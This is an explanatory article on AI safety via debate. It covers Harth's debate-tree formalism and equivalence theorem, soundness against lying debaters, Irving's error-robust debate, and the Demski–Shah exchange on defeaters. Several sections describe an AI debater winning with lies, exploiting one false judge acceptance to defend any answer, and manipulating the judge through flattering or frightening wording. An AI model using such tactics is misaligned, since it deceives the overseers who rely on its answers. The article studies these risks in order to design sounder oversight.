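Harth thought that people should use debate trees outside debates too. A tree presents a subject in layers, where X is true because of Y₁ to Y₄, Y₁ is true because of something else, and a reader follows only the branches she doubts. He was almost certain that textbooks in a better world would present proofs in a similar form. Readers of his post pointed out that Wikipedia already works this way between articles, since anyone who does not understand a term can click on it, although each article is linear. The main difference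 from a textbook is that a debate tree can repeat a proof wherever it is needed. A textbook author who needs the same lemma in two chapters proves it once and refers back, but a debate tree can include the proof in both places without making the debate longer, because a debate follows only one branch.

### The hypothesis

In any given tree, the second debater wants to reach a statement that the judge cannot verify. She therefore takes the most difficult path, where the difficulty of a path is that of its last statement. Harth accordingly defined the difficulty of a whole tree T as the difficulty of its most difficult path:

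d_h(T) = max_p d_h(p), where p ranges over the paths in T.

The first debater knows what her opponent will do, so she picks the tree whose most difficult path is easiest. Suppose tree U has 99 paths with a difficulty of 0.1 and one with a difficulty of 1.2, while all 100 paths in tree W have a difficulty of 0.9. The first debater should choose W, even though U is much easier on average, because in U the second debater would choose the path with a difficulty of 1.2 and win.

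If both play this way, a debate about question q ends at a statement with a difficulty of

min_T max_p d_h(p),

where T ranges over all debate trees whose root is a_q, the correct answer to q.

Since 1 is the greatest difficulty the judge can manage, the Ideal Debate Factored Cognition Hypothesis for a judge h and a set of questions Q is

**for every q in Q: min_T max_p d_h(p) ≤ 1.**

The hypothesis is that every question in Q has a debate tree for its correct answer in which the judge can verify the last statement, whatever choices the second debater makes.

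There is a separate hypothesis for each judge h and set of questions Q. The hypothesis may be true for an accountant judging questions about tax returns but false for the same accountant judging questions about immunology. It is false if even one question in Q lacks a suitable tree, so it would be an extremely strong claim if Q contained all questions and a modest one if Q contained only school arithmetic.

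Harth provisionally assumed that each question has exactly one correct answer. Some questions have several, such as a request for any prime above 100. For these, it would be natural to require only that at least one correct answer have a suitable tree. He still assumed that the first debater makes only true statements, and treated lies separately.

### A multiplication as a debate tree

Harth mentioned "What is 987·123?" as a question that debate and HCH would break up in the same way. The problem is small enough to show its whole tree. Suppose the first debater answers 121,401 and multiplies 987 by 100, by 20 and by 3. The difficulties in the table are made-up numbers for a judge who is fairly good at mental arithmetic.

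| Statement | Difficulty | Explanation in the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| **s₀.** 987 × 123 = 121,401 | 3 | M1 to M5 |
| **M1.** 987 × 100 = 98,700 | 0.2 | none |
| **M2.** 987 × 20 = 19,740 | 0.7 | none |
| **M3.** 987 × 3 = 2,961 | 0.6 | none |
| **M4.** 98,700 + 19,740 + 2,961 = 121,401 | 1.4 | M4a to M4c |
| **M5.** M1, M2, M3 and M4 imply s₀ | 0.5 | none |
| **M4a.** 98,700 + 19,740 = 118,440 | 0.6 | none |
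| **M4b.** 118,440 + 2,961 = 121,401 | 0.7 | none |
| **M4c.** M4a and M4b imply M4 | 0.2 | none |

A debate that follows this tree can end at any of the seven statements that have no explanation. The most difficult are M2 and M4b, at 0.7, so the tree has a difficulty of 0.7 and the first debater wins. The second debater may point to M4, but this only leads to M4a, M4b and M4c, all of which the judge can verify.

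If the first debater plans to stop at M4, her tree has a difficulty of 1.4. The second debater points to M4, and the judge cannot add three four- and five-digit numbers at once with enough confidence, so the first debater loses even though her answer and explanation are correct. If she gives no explanation, the difficulty is 3. Splitting M2 further would not lower the difficulty of the tree, because M4b would still be at 0.7. She would have to find easier explanations for both.

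The first debater could also use the fact that 987 is 1,000 − 13, and say that 1,000 × 123 is 123,000 (0.1), that 13 × 123 is 1,599 (0.8), that 123,000 − 1,599 is 121,401 (0.6), and that these three facts imply s₀ (0.9, because the judge has to see why one subtracts). This tree needs only one explanation and has a difficulty of 0.9. Either tree satisfies the hypothesis for this question. By Harth's formula, the first debater chooses the tree with difficulty 0.7, although its debates can take longer.

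### Sets of explainable statements

Harth then looked at the problem without players. He began with the statements that the judge can verify directly:

D(0) = {s : d_h(s) ≤ 1}.

The next set, D(1), contains all of these and also every statement that has an explanation consisting entirely of members of D(0). The construction continues in the same way:

D(k+1) = D(k) together with every s that has an explanation whose members are all in D(k).

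The implication statement is one of those members, so it must also be in D(k). Each set contains the one before it. D_h is the union of all these sets, so a statement belongs to D_h if it belongs to D(k) for some finite k. The members of D_h are the recursively explainable statements.

If the judge's Cognition Space for the multiplication contains only the statements in the table, the seven statements without an explanation are in D(0). M4 enters at D(1), because M4a, M4b and M4c are all in D(0). The answer s₀ enters at D(2), because its explanation includes M4, which is not in D(0). If the Cognition Space also contains the subtraction route, s₀ enters at D(1), because all four statements on that route are in D(0). The level at which a statement enters is the number of layers in its shallowest successful explanation.

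That number does not measure difficulty. Harth described these statements as having explanations in terms of progressively easier ones. They usually do, but his definition does not require it. For example, the shortest proof of a modest fact sometimes uses a general theorem that is much harder to verify than the fact itself. A statement with a difficulty of 2 can therefore be explained by one with a difficulty of 5, as long as the harder one has an explanation that ends in statements the judge can verify. Steadily falling difficulty does not guarantee success either, since a chain of statements at 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on gets easier at every step but never reaches 1.

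### The theorem and its proof

Harth's theorem connects these sets with the game:

**For any judge h and any set of questions Q, the Ideal Debate Factored Cognition Hypothesis holds for h and Q if and only if a_q is in D_h for every q in Q.**

The hypothesis also defines the set of statements that the first debater can defend against any opponent. X(k) is the set of statements that have a debate tree with difficulty at most 1 and depth at most k. A tree's depth is the number of edges on its longest path down from the root, so it is also the largest number of explanations the first debater may have to give in one debate. Harth proved that X(k) = D(k) for every k. The proof below is his, with a few missing cases filled in. It assumes that a debate can end only at a statement for which the tree contains no explanation.

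The proof is by induction, starting with k = 0. A tree of depth 0 consists of the root alone, so the only possible ending is s itself, and the difficulty of the tree is d_h(s). Its difficulty is at most 1 exactly when d_h(s) ≤ 1, which is the definition of D(0). Hence X(0) = D(0).

Now suppose that X(k) = D(k) for some k. It remains to show that X(k+1) = D(k+1), which takes an argument in each direction.

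*From explanations to a tree.* Let s be in D(k+1). If s is already in D(k), then by assumption it has a suitable tree of depth at most k, so s is in X(k+1). Otherwise s has an explanation (s₁, …, sₙ₊₁) whose members are all in D(k). By assumption, each member sⱼ has a tree Tⱼ of depth at most k and difficulty at most 1. We build a tree for s by putting s at the top, placing the explanation under it, and attaching to each sⱼ whatever lies below sⱼ in Tⱼ. Every debate in this tree goes from s to one of the sⱼ and then continues as in Tⱼ, so it ends at a statement the judge can verify. The tree is at most one layer deeper than the deepest Tⱼ, so s is in X(k+1).

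*From a tree to explanations.* Let s be in X(k+1), and take a tree that shows this. If the tree contains no explanation for s, the debate ends at s, so d_h(s) ≤ 1 and s is in D(0). Otherwise the root has exactly one explanation (s₁, …, sₙ₊₁) below it. Removing the root leaves n + 1 smaller trees, one rooted at each sⱼ, with depth at most k. Every ending in these trees is also an ending in the original tree, so its difficulty is at most 1. Each sⱼ is therefore in X(k) and, by assumption, in D(k). So (s₁, …, sₙ₊₁) is an explanation for s whose members are all in D(k), and s is in D(k+1).

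The two sets therefore agree at every level. If every tree has some finite depth, taking the union over all k gives the theorem.

In the multiplication example, the argument from explanations to a tree starts with seven trees of depth 0, one for each statement the judge can verify directly. Joining M4a, M4b and M4c under M4 makes a tree of depth 1, and joining that tree with M1, M2, M3 and M5 under s₀ makes the full tree. The argument in the other direction starts with the full tree and splits it from the top down.

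The result for each level is more informative than the theorem, because real debates have limited length. If the organisers allow three explanations, the first debater can be sure of winning exactly when her answer is in D(3). Membership in D_h doesn't limit how many explanations she might need, since k may be any finite number.

### Facts, rules and AND–OR trees

Logicians and computer scientists knew constructions like D_h long before anyone proposed debate. Sergot (2005), in *Minimal models and fixpoint semantics for definite logic programs*, described one for databases of facts and rules. The rule A ← A₁, …, Aₙ means that A holds if A₁ to Aₙ all hold. The construction starts with the facts and repeatedly adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all present. The union of all the stages is the smallest set that contains the facts and is closed under the rules, meaning that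 no rule can add to it.

To get D_h, take the statements in D(0) as the facts and turn every explanation into a rule. The explanation (s₁, …, sₙ₊₁) for s becomes

s ← s₁, …, sₙ₊₁.

After k rounds of adding conclusions, the database contains exactly D(k). D_h is therefore the smallest set that contains everything the judge can verify directly and every statement with an explanation whose members are all in the set.

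The word "smallest" excludes circular arguments. One of Sergot's examples has only two rules, p ← q and q ← p, and no facts. The set {p, q} is closed under these rules, and each member supports the other. The empty set is also closed and is smaller, so neither p nor q follows. In a debate, p might be "the witness is honest" and q "her account is accurate". The first debater could cite q to explain p and p to explain q, and the judge might accept both inferences. But if the judge can verify neither claim directly and no other explanation exists, neither belongs to D_h, because each would have to enter before the other.

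An argument can also go on forever without being circular. Another of Sergot's examples contains the fact q(0) and the rule p(X) ← p(f(X)), so p(0) depends on p(f(0)), which depends on p(f(f(0))), and so on. Each claim is different and is supported by a rule, but the smallest closed set contains only q(0) because the chain never reaches a fact.

AND–OR trees, a standard tool for problem solving in AI, show how the construction relates to the game. Such a tree contains all the ways of reducing a problem to smaller ones. A problem is solvable if at least one method works for it (OR), and a method works if every subproblem it produces is solvable (AND). In Ideal Debate, the problems are statements and the methods are explanations. The first debater chooses at the OR points because she needs only one explanation that works, and the second debater chooses at the AND points because she needs only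 one statement that fails. A debate tree is what remains of the AND–OR tree after the first debater has picked one branch at every OR point where she does not stop, with all the branches at the AND points left for her opponent to choose from. Programmers use the same trees to work out whether a player can force a win, with that player's moves as the OR points and the opponent's as the AND points.

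### Corrections to the definitions

Some of Harth's definitions need small changes before the proof works as written, though his intention is clear in most cases. The points below are not in his posts, except for the rule that every debate must end, which was part of his game from the start, and a rewording of the hypothesis that he suggested.

The most serious problem is that Harth defined a path through a tree as a sequence of nodes together with any statement in the last node, even one that the tree goes on to explain. The full multiplication tree would then contain a path that stops at s₀, with a difficulty of 3, and another that stops at M4, with a difficulty of 1.4. The maximum would be 3 whatever the first debater had planned for the layers below. In general, no tree could be easier than its root, so the hypothesis would hold only if the judge could verify every correct answer without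 help. X(k) would shrink to D(0) for every k, and the theorem would be false whenever an explanation allows the judge to accept something new.

To fix this, paths should end only at statements for which the first debater's tree contains no explanation, because under the rules of the game only she can end a debate, and she does so at those statements. Harth relies on this reading when he combines several trees into one in his proof, because he assumes that every path continues into one of the smaller trees.

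A more technical problem is that Harth wanted to allow a tree to explain the same thing in several places, but he defined the nodes as a set of sequences, and a set cannot contain the same sequence twice. If two branches use the same lemma with the same explanation, they share the node for that explanation, and the result is no longer a tree. This can happen when the proof joins the trees for s₁ to sₙ₊₁. Labelling each node with its position solves the problem, because two nodes can then carry the same sequence.

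With these two changes, the rule that debates must end becomes essential. Take any statement s, however difficult. The sequence

(s, "s implies s")

meets the definition of an explanation, and the judge can verify its second member at a glance. Suppose the first debater plans to explain s in this way, to explain the new s in the same way, and so on without end. The tree never stops at s, so its only endings are copies of "s implies s", all of them trivial. It would have a difficulty of perhaps 0.1, and the first debater could defend anything. Harth's broader definition of a path would have prevented this by accident, since it includes the path that stops at s. Under the corrected definition, the tree must have no branch that goes on forever. The first debater then has to stop at some copy of s, and the judge has to verify s itself.

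The rule has to apply to the whole plan, not only to the debates in which the second debater picks something easy. If the second debater points to "s implies s" in the first round, the debate ends at once, even though the plan contains an endless branch.

The theorem also needs every tree to have a maximum depth, because D_h contains only statements that enter at some finite level. A tree can lack a maximum depth even if every debate ends. For example, an explanation could have infinitely many members s₁, s₂, s₃, …, where the judge can verify the implication and the first debater needs n further explanations to defend sₙ. Every debate would end, but the second debater could make it as long as she liked by choosing a statement further down the list. The first debater could defend the statement at the top, but it would be in no D(k) unless there were a shorter way to defend it.

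Harth's explanations are finite, which rules this out. Suppose a tree with finite explanations had infinitely many nodes. The explanation below the root contains only finitely many statements, so at least one of them must have infinitely many nodes below it. The same argument applies to that statement's explanation, and repeating it traces out a branch that never ends, which the rules forbid. This is Kőnig's lemma. Finite explanations and finite play therefore make the whole tree finite, so it has a greatest depth. Sergot gave the corresponding condition for rules. If each rule has finitely many conditions, the union of the finite stages is closed, while in general one may have to continue beyond all of them.

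Finally, the minimum in the formula may not exist. The first debater may have infinitely many trees to choose from, with difficulties of 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on. None is the easiest, and she loses with every one because its difficulty is above 1, even though the difficulties come arbitrarily close to 1. Harth's rewording avoids this problem by requiring only that every question in Q have some debate tree with a difficulty of at most 1.

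### How much the theorem proves

After these corrections, the two sides of the theorem are very close. The hypothesis is that a tree exists in which the judge can verify every ending. A statement is in D_h if one can build it up in layers from what the judge can verify. These layers form such a tree, which is why the proof is short. The proof uses no facts about human reasoning or AI systems. Harth wrote that there had probably been no huge surprises up to this point. He valued the formalism mainly as a check on his understanding, because his first attempt had looked different and he later thought it was wrong.

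The theorem holds for any difficulties, including absurd ones. If a judge could verify "1 + 1 = 2" (difficulty 0.1) and, for every true answer a_q, could also verify "1 + 1 = 2 implies a_q" (difficulty 0.5), then every true answer would be in D(1), from the next prime minister's name to the proof of any theorem. No real person is like this, because everyone knows that 1 + 1 = 2, so verifying the implication is about as hard as verifying a_q itself. But Harth's definition of a Cognition Space does not require the difficulty of an implication to fit the difficulties of the statements it connects. The theorem takes d_h as given, so any relevant facts about people have to be built into d_h.

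Harth took the theorem to mean that debate is "nicely behaved in the limit", because the outcome can be described without mentioning the debaters, even though they are two powerful agents pulling in opposite directions. A researcher who wants to know whether debate could settle a question can ask whether the answer has an explanation that goes down to statements a particular judge can verify, without having to predict the debaters' strategies. Iterated amplification has no such result, because HCH may fail to find an easy explanation even when one exists.

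For a single question, the hypothesis is much easier to confirm than to refute. Someone can confirm it by writing down one suitable tree, whose endings anyone can inspect. Refuting it requires showing that every possible explanation leads somewhere to a statement the judge cannot verify. Failing to find a tree proves little, because a maximally powerful debater searches through all explanations, including those no human has thought of. People therefore cannot test the hypothesis directly for most interesting questions, though they can argue about it.

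Where the hypothesis is true, it guarantees only that honesty can win. Harth called it necessary but perhaps not sufficient, because the first debater might also be able to win with a lie. The equivalence holds only if both debaters are maximally powerful.

### Large trees and short debates

The hypothesis sets no limit on the size of a tree, and trees grow quickly. If every explanation has four statements, including the implication, and every branch is ten explanations deep, the tree has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible final statements. The judge would need two years of nonstop work to check them all at one minute each. In a debate, she sees only ten explanations, or forty statements apart from the answer, and tries to verify one statement.

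At a depth of twenty, the tree has about 1.1 trillion possible final statements, while the transcript only doubles to eighty. Irving and colleagues made the same comparison in 2018, arguing that a single path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the entire tree. In Harth's model, that evidence is conclusive if the first debater is honest. The second debater always goes to the most difficult final statement, so if the judge can verify it, she could have verified any other.

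The length of a debate also depends on how the first debater arranges her argument. Suppose she claims that a bank account holds £1,830 after 1,024 transactions. She could explain this by the balance after 1,023 transactions and the amount of the last one, then explain that balance in the same way, and so on. The second debater could make her go back through the whole list, which would take 1,023 explanations. The first debater would do better to halve the list each time, as Alice halved the range in the prime-counting debate. She gives the balance after 512 transactions, and the second debater picks the first or the second 512. After ten such explanations, a single transaction remains.

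If the judge finds the endings of both trees equally easy, Harth's formula assigns the trees the same difficulty. The number of steps would still be decisive for an actual judge, who could follow ten in an afternoon but would probably lose track long before the thousandth.

A short debate is informative only because of how the second debater chooses statements. Suppose the judge can verify all but one of the 1,048,576 possible final statements in the tree. A second debater who knows where that statement is can reach it by choosing correctly among four statements ten times, and so wins every debate. One who chooses at random reaches it in about one debate in a million, so the judge would nearly always verify the final statement and declare the first debater the winner, even though the tree does not meet Harth's condition.

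## Dishonest answers and fallible judges, December 2020

The hypothesis leaves open whether the first debater could also win with a lie. Harth expected that if she could, she would lie whenever that was easier or safer. He therefore dropped the assumption that she makes only true statements and examined debates in which she defends a false answer.

### Keeping the debate on a false statement

Harth added three assumptions. Every statement in the judge's Cognition Space is either true or false. Every question has at least one false answer, which the first debater may choose to defend. And every explanation of a false statement contains at least one false statement.

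The last assumption follows from the implication statement, which ensures that a claim is true if everything in its explanation is. Suppose the shop closes at six, it is now seven, and the first debater claims that the shop is open. She can lie about the closing time or the current time. If she gets both right, she has to lie in the implication statement by claiming that a shop that closes at six is open at seven.

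The second debater has unlimited abilities, so she can always find the false statement and point to it. The first debater then has to explain it, her new explanation also contains a false statement, and the second debater points to that one. The first debater decides when to stop, but whenever she does, the judge is looking at a falsehood. (Debaters with limited abilities cannot always do this, because of the obfuscated arguments problem.)

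Harth did not turn this into a theorem, but it takes only one more assumption, that the judge never verifies a false statement:

**If every explanation of a false statement contains a false statement, and the judge never verifies a false statement, then D_h contains only true statements.**

The proof is by induction on k. D(0) contains only statements the judge can verify, which are true by assumption. Now suppose that everything in D(k) is true, and let s be a statement that enters at D(k+1). Then s has an explanation whose members are all in D(k) and are therefore true. A false statement has no explanation whose members are all true, so s is true, and by induction every level contains only true statements.

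By Harth's equivalence theorem, D_h is also the set of statements that the first debater can defend against any opponent. If the hypothesis also holds, she can always win with the correct answer to any question in Q, and she loses with a false one if the second debater plays well. Logicians want the same two properties, completeness and soundness, in a proof system. A complete system proves every truth it is supposed to prove, and a sound one proves no falsehoods. The hypothesis is a completeness claim, which is of little use without soundness, because a judge who accepted everything would satisfy the hypothesis.

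### One false statement that looks obvious

The organisers of a debate can observe only whether the judge is convinced, so in practice a difficulty of at most 1 has to mean that she ends up very confident in the statement. People are sometimes very confident in falsehoods, so the assumption about the judge is not trivial, though it may sound that way because in ordinary English nobody can verify a falsehood. Harth saw that a lying first debater would need a last statement that looks simple and obviously true but is false. He thought this sounded extremely hard to achieve.

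She needs only one such statement, if she can make her lie depend on it. Suppose she claims that 987 × 123 is 121,501, which is 100 too many. She gives the correct partial products, 98,700, 19,740 and 2,961, and claims that they add up to 121,501. When the second debater points to this sum, the first debater splits it into 98,700 + 19,740 = 118,540 and 118,540 + 2,961 = 121,501. Only the first equation is false, because 98,700 + 19,740 is 118,440. If the judge mistakenly accepts that equation, the judge accepts every statement at which the debate can end, and the first debater wins.

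The same mistake lets the first debater defend many other false answers. The first debater can establish the true sum, 118,440, in smaller steps that the judge gets right. Together with the false sum, this implies that 118,540 = 118,440, so 100 = 0 and 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides of 1 = 0 by any number shows that this number is 0, so all numbers are equal. Each inference is valid and needs only school algebra. The first debater can now defend any answer, for example that 987 × 123 is 5, with a tree in which the only false ending is the one sum the judge gets wrong. One false equation in D(0) therefore puts every equation between numbers in D_h. A judge who saw "1 = 0" in the transcript would protest, but under the rules she judges only the last statement.

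Mistakes outside mathematics probably do less damage. Few people would accept that a contradiction about a shop's opening hours implies anything about the safety of a vaccine, so the first debater would need a mistake more closely related to her lie.

Such mistakes matter even if the judge rarely makes them, because the first debater looks for them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in AI agents that do safety research, where optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, which a panel of similar people would share.

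Irving (2025) proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, part of his work for the UK's AI Security Institute. He assumed that the judge is wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. In his version of debate, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob first fixes a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of questions, and he may replace the judge's answers to those questions with his own. If both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds despite errors on a fraction ε of questions.

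In the multiplication example, Bob would overrule the judge on the false sum, and the lie would fail. He could also overrule her on a true statement, such as 987 × 20 = 19,740. But Alice knows his rule in advance, so she could calculate 987 × 123 as 123,000 − 1,599 instead. She loses only if his allowance is large enough to block every way of calculating the product. This protection against lies may therefore make a true answer with only one line of support impossible to defend.

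Bob's rule may cover far too many questions to write down, so Irving borrowed a device from cross-examination. He used a copy of Bob made before the debate, which he called Cliff. Cliff says whether Bob overrules the judge on any given question. The organisers reset Cliff after each question so that he cannot adapt his answers, and they test him on a sample of questions to check that he does not overrule the judge too often.

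The harder problem is deciding which set of questions ε is a fraction of. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could measure ε without known answers to compare with the judge's. In a pessimistic analogy from the discussion, the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops, and the judge is a device that answers such questions. Bob has to overrule the device only on programs relevant to this one, a tiny fraction of all programs, so Alice can hardly ever win. Irving replied that larger teams with more time can sometimes supply more accurate answers. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this was not an amazing option, since it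 bases ε on how much protection the system can tolerate, which may differ from how much it needs.

### Manipulating the judge

The soundness argument treats the judge as someone with fixed abilities who reads a statement and either accepts it or not. Harth also had an intuition opposite to his hopeful one. He thought that a battle of wits between a person and an AI system that may be far more intelligent than she is sounded like doom, even with strict rules. The first debater might only appear to follow the format. For example, she might write lines that pass for statements but are worded to frighten or flatter the judge into agreement.

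He strongly suspected that running Ideal Debate literally would end in disaster. He thought the judge would at least need the power to stop the debate early and declare a winner. The second debater would probably also need a way to claim that manipulation was taking place.

Harth described this as a trade-off. In the original, free-form debate, the second debater can say as much as the first and warn the judge in her own words, but the theory guarantees little. Ideal Debate's strict format allows a proof but exposes the judge to more manipulation. He was inclined to stay as close to Ideal Debate as possible while dealing with the manipulation.

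Even the smallest of his changes creates a problem. A second debater who is about to lose to an honest opponent would accuse that opponent of manipulation, since the accusation carries no risk for a debater who is already losing. The judge would then have to decide whether the accusation is fair, and neither Harth's trees nor his theorem covers that decision.

### Statements that are merely probable

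A reader of Harth's post raised a different doubt. He wrote that if only one debater makes statements, the judge must strictly require each one to be 100% true, and that such a system seems hard to apply outside formal mathematics. Few claims about history, medicine or policy are that certain.

A small calculation shows why the judge has to be strict. Suppose an argument has twenty independent steps, each 95% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the judge accepts any statement that is 95% likely, she accepts whichever step the second debater picks, and the first debater wins with an argument that probably contains an error. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

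The judge could do better by considering why she is looking at this particular step. If the second debater knows which steps are false and always points to one when there is one, the chosen step is true only if all twenty are. The judge should then give it a 36% chance of being true, even though it would look 95% likely if she came across it anywhere else.

To be 95% sure of the whole argument, she would need to be about 99.7% sure of each of the twenty steps. In the tree with 1,048,576 possible endings, each ending would need to have no more than about a one in 20 million chance of being false. Nobody can be that sure of an ordinary factual claim. A judge who requires that much certainty will reject nearly every true answer outside mathematics, but a judge who requires less will accept false answers.

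The probability that all twenty steps are true depends on how their errors are related, even when each step is 95% likely to be true. If all the steps depend on the word of one witness, they may be true or false together, and the probability is then 0.95. If the errors never coincide, so that exactly one step is false in every possible case, the probability is 0. Any value in between is also possible. The first debater could turn uncertain claims into definite ones, such as "on this evidence, it is 95% likely that the letter is genuine", but she would also have to state how the uncertainties depend on one another and defend that statement. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing methods such as debate still have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

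The reader suggested letting both debaters make statements. They could take turns arguing, and if the judge accepted an argument from each, the shorter argument would win. This would favour simple arguments, but a short argument can be wrong, and correcting a lie often takes more words than telling it.

### Demski's defeaters

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski (2020) started from the judge's fallibility and tried to avoid relying on trees of explanations. He was unsure whether HCH was the right standard for good answers and whether debate would come close to it, but he thought there was another argument for debate.

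The argument builds on Stuart Armstrong's point that even someone with a perfect model of a human evaluator could not safely pick the option the evaluator likes best, because the evaluator makes mistakes and the favourite may be terrible. Armstrong later hypothesised that if an option is bad, there is always a way to explain why to a person. Demski called such an explanation a defeater. He thought the hypothesis was neither clearly true nor clearly false, but found it hard to say what it would mean for something to violate our values if nobody could ever explain the violation to us.

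A judge with a trustworthy source of defeaters could avoid the worst options. But an AI system trained only to criticise would learn to argue cleverly against almost anything. Demski therefore assumed that bad arguments also have defeaters, including those presented as defeaters themselves, and designed a game so that players would not gain by making bad arguments.

One player opens with a proposal, and the two take turns. Each turn has a certain probability of ending the game, which also ends when neither player has more to say. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new contribution as if nobody would refute it. If it seems to defeat the previous argument decisively, its author gains 1 point and her opponent loses 2. If it doesn't, or if she concedes, she gets nothing.

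In Demski's example, someone has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first player recommends buying a kitten. The second replies that the finder may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking donuts to work every day until the money runs out. This convinces the judge, so the second player has 1 point and the first has −2. The first player then points out that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that people at the office are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second player concedes. Both finish on −1. If the second player had conceded straight away, both would have finished on 0.

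The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the game may end before anyone answers a lie. Let p be the probability that it ends after a given turn. A player who tells a convincing lie gains 1 point and, if the game continues, loses the penalty when her opponent refutes her. With a penalty of 1, she can expect 1 − (1 − p) = p points, which is always positive, so lying beats conceding. With a penalty of 2, she can expect 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, which is negative if p is below one half. If p = 0.1, she can expect +0.1 points with the smaller penalty and −0.8 with the larger. Points also accumulate, so a player who has lied once has no extra reason to keep lying.

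Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by abandoning alone. Demski acknowledged that there may be other equilibria. If every argument has a fake counterargument that at first convinces the judge, either player can gain 1 point at any time by making the other lose 2, and a player who expects this does best to resign early. Demski roughly estimated that lying would have to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth for the game to push players towards honesty. Even the honest equilibrium is awkward for training, because honest players concede as soon as they can and so get little practice at refuting lies.

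Vojtech Kovarik had analysed debate in a similar way but concluded that it must be zero-sum. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in her opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise her chance of winning by 5% but have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. She will mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose. Demski accepted the point about confused judges but thought that his own game had an advantage, because developers could punish lying if they had a tool that detected it. They could not do so in a zero-sum debate, where one player is supposed to lie.

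Demski also claimed less for debate than Irving and colleagues had in 2018. For example, a judge who has to approve a delivery route through many cities might accept any route that the AI describes as "peaceful" or "democratic", without checking its length. A second player can point this out, and the judge then adds up the distances. The extra turn corrects her mistake, but she could have checked the answer by herself. Demski therefore thought that his argument supported only NP, where a short piece of evidence is enough, and not PSPACE. For harder questions, the judge might use already trained debaters to settle subquestions.

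Readers doubted the assumption about defeaters. One pointed out that a flaw needs a simple description and that the judge must also see that the description fits the argument in front of her. Another observed that a correction is often longer and harder to follow than the error. He imagined someone with a popular-science understanding of quantum mechanics who has a week to prepare for a mathematical test with the help of two superintelligent systems. One tries to help her do well and the other tries to make her fail, and she doesn't know which is which. He expected her to fail, because a few well-chosen half-truths would ruin her understanding. A third asked what happens if every reply must be twice as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 minutes, the tenth takes more than 85 hours.

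### Demski and Shah on trees and equilibria

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Demski was still relying on factored cognition. He argued that if bad arguments always have defeaters and the players can find them, then every correct answer has a tree that a person can check. He called this conclusion Weak Factored Cognition.

His tree consists of objections and replies. Let B be the best defeater of an answer A, and let C be the best defeater of B. The judge confirms that B seems to defeat A and that C seems to defeat B. To find out whether C holds up, she checks the next objection and reply, and so on down the tree. If the last reply has no defeater, A stands. But the judge cannot check that B is the *best* defeater of A. Shah thought that she could take this on faith, since a player with a better objection would have used it. Demski answered that a person cannot verify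 a tree whose endings are taken on faith. He allowed that a judge with access to debaters who already play perfectly would have grounds for that faith.

Demski's main counterexample was the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose he ate fish, and no surviving evidence shows it. "Fish" is the correct answer, but there is no convincing argument for it. An opponent can reply that the player who gave this answer has offered no support, and that reply is a defeater with no defeater of its own. Demski had assumed that bad arguments have defeaters, but this doesn't imply that true answers have good arguments.

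Shah said he had used "correct answer" to mean something more like what we would want an AI system to tell us, given everything it knows. For the question about Plato's lunch, that answer would be that nobody can tell. Demski then changed the example to PSPACE problems, which he supposed HCH could answer, though he had no reason to think his game could. Shah eventually recognised that he had been treating an honest answer as one whose supporting arguments run out of defeaters. On that definition his tree exists almost automatically, but we learn little from it about the answers that factored cognition is supposed to reach. According to Demski's summary, Shah conceded that the assumptions about defeaters do not seem to imply Weak Factored Cognition.

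The two also disagreed about whether the scoring had to be so unusual. Demski worried that in a zero-sum debate a losing player would never concede, because conceding means certain defeat. If she can always find another convincing reply, whoever happens to speak last wins, so continuing gives her an even chance. He illustrated this with a liar who argues that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, and 2 + 2 is one less than 2 + 3. Asked to justify 2 + 3 = 6, she can say that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on for ever. Every inference is valid, but the argument never reaches a statement that she has to defend on its own.

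Harth's rules block this move. A first debater who defends 2 + 2 = 5 must eventually stop at an equation the judge will reject, such as 2 + 9 = 12, and the second debater cannot argue at all. Shah reasoned, much as Harth had, that an honest player wins any debate without a time limit if she has a finite tree of claims that the judge can check and her opponent must either concede or attack those claims. Demski agreed, provided the rules do force the opponent to attack them. In the free-form debate of 2018, the opponent could ignore them and start an endless argument instead.

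Shah then used the question of termination to criticize Demski's scoring. Suppose that every argument, honest or not, has some reply that convinces the judge. The players then see only that any statement can be defeated, so nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski's rule might even make things worse. The first player could open with a lie, and the second, who knows how to refute it, might concede for fear of losing 2 points to a dishonest counter-reply. Demski agreed that this was really bad.

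He added a note to his post conceding that he had no strong argument for non-zero-sum scoring. If a liar can keep producing convincing replies forever, the judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring rule. If the liar eventually runs out of convincing replies, zero-sum scoring already favours honesty.

Unlike Shah, Demski did not want to assume that some honest arguments have no convincing reply. He thought it safer to assume that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find words that would turn a person against anything. He still hoped that such words would be much harder to find than honest objections, at least during training. A system that had learned to argue honestly would then benefit from lying only if it learned to lie well in a single training step, so it might never start. This argument concerns how training proceeds rather than equilibria,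 and Demski thought it would be difficult to gain confidence in its assumptions. Spelling it out left him somewhat less convinced by debate.

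## Which answers are recursively explainable

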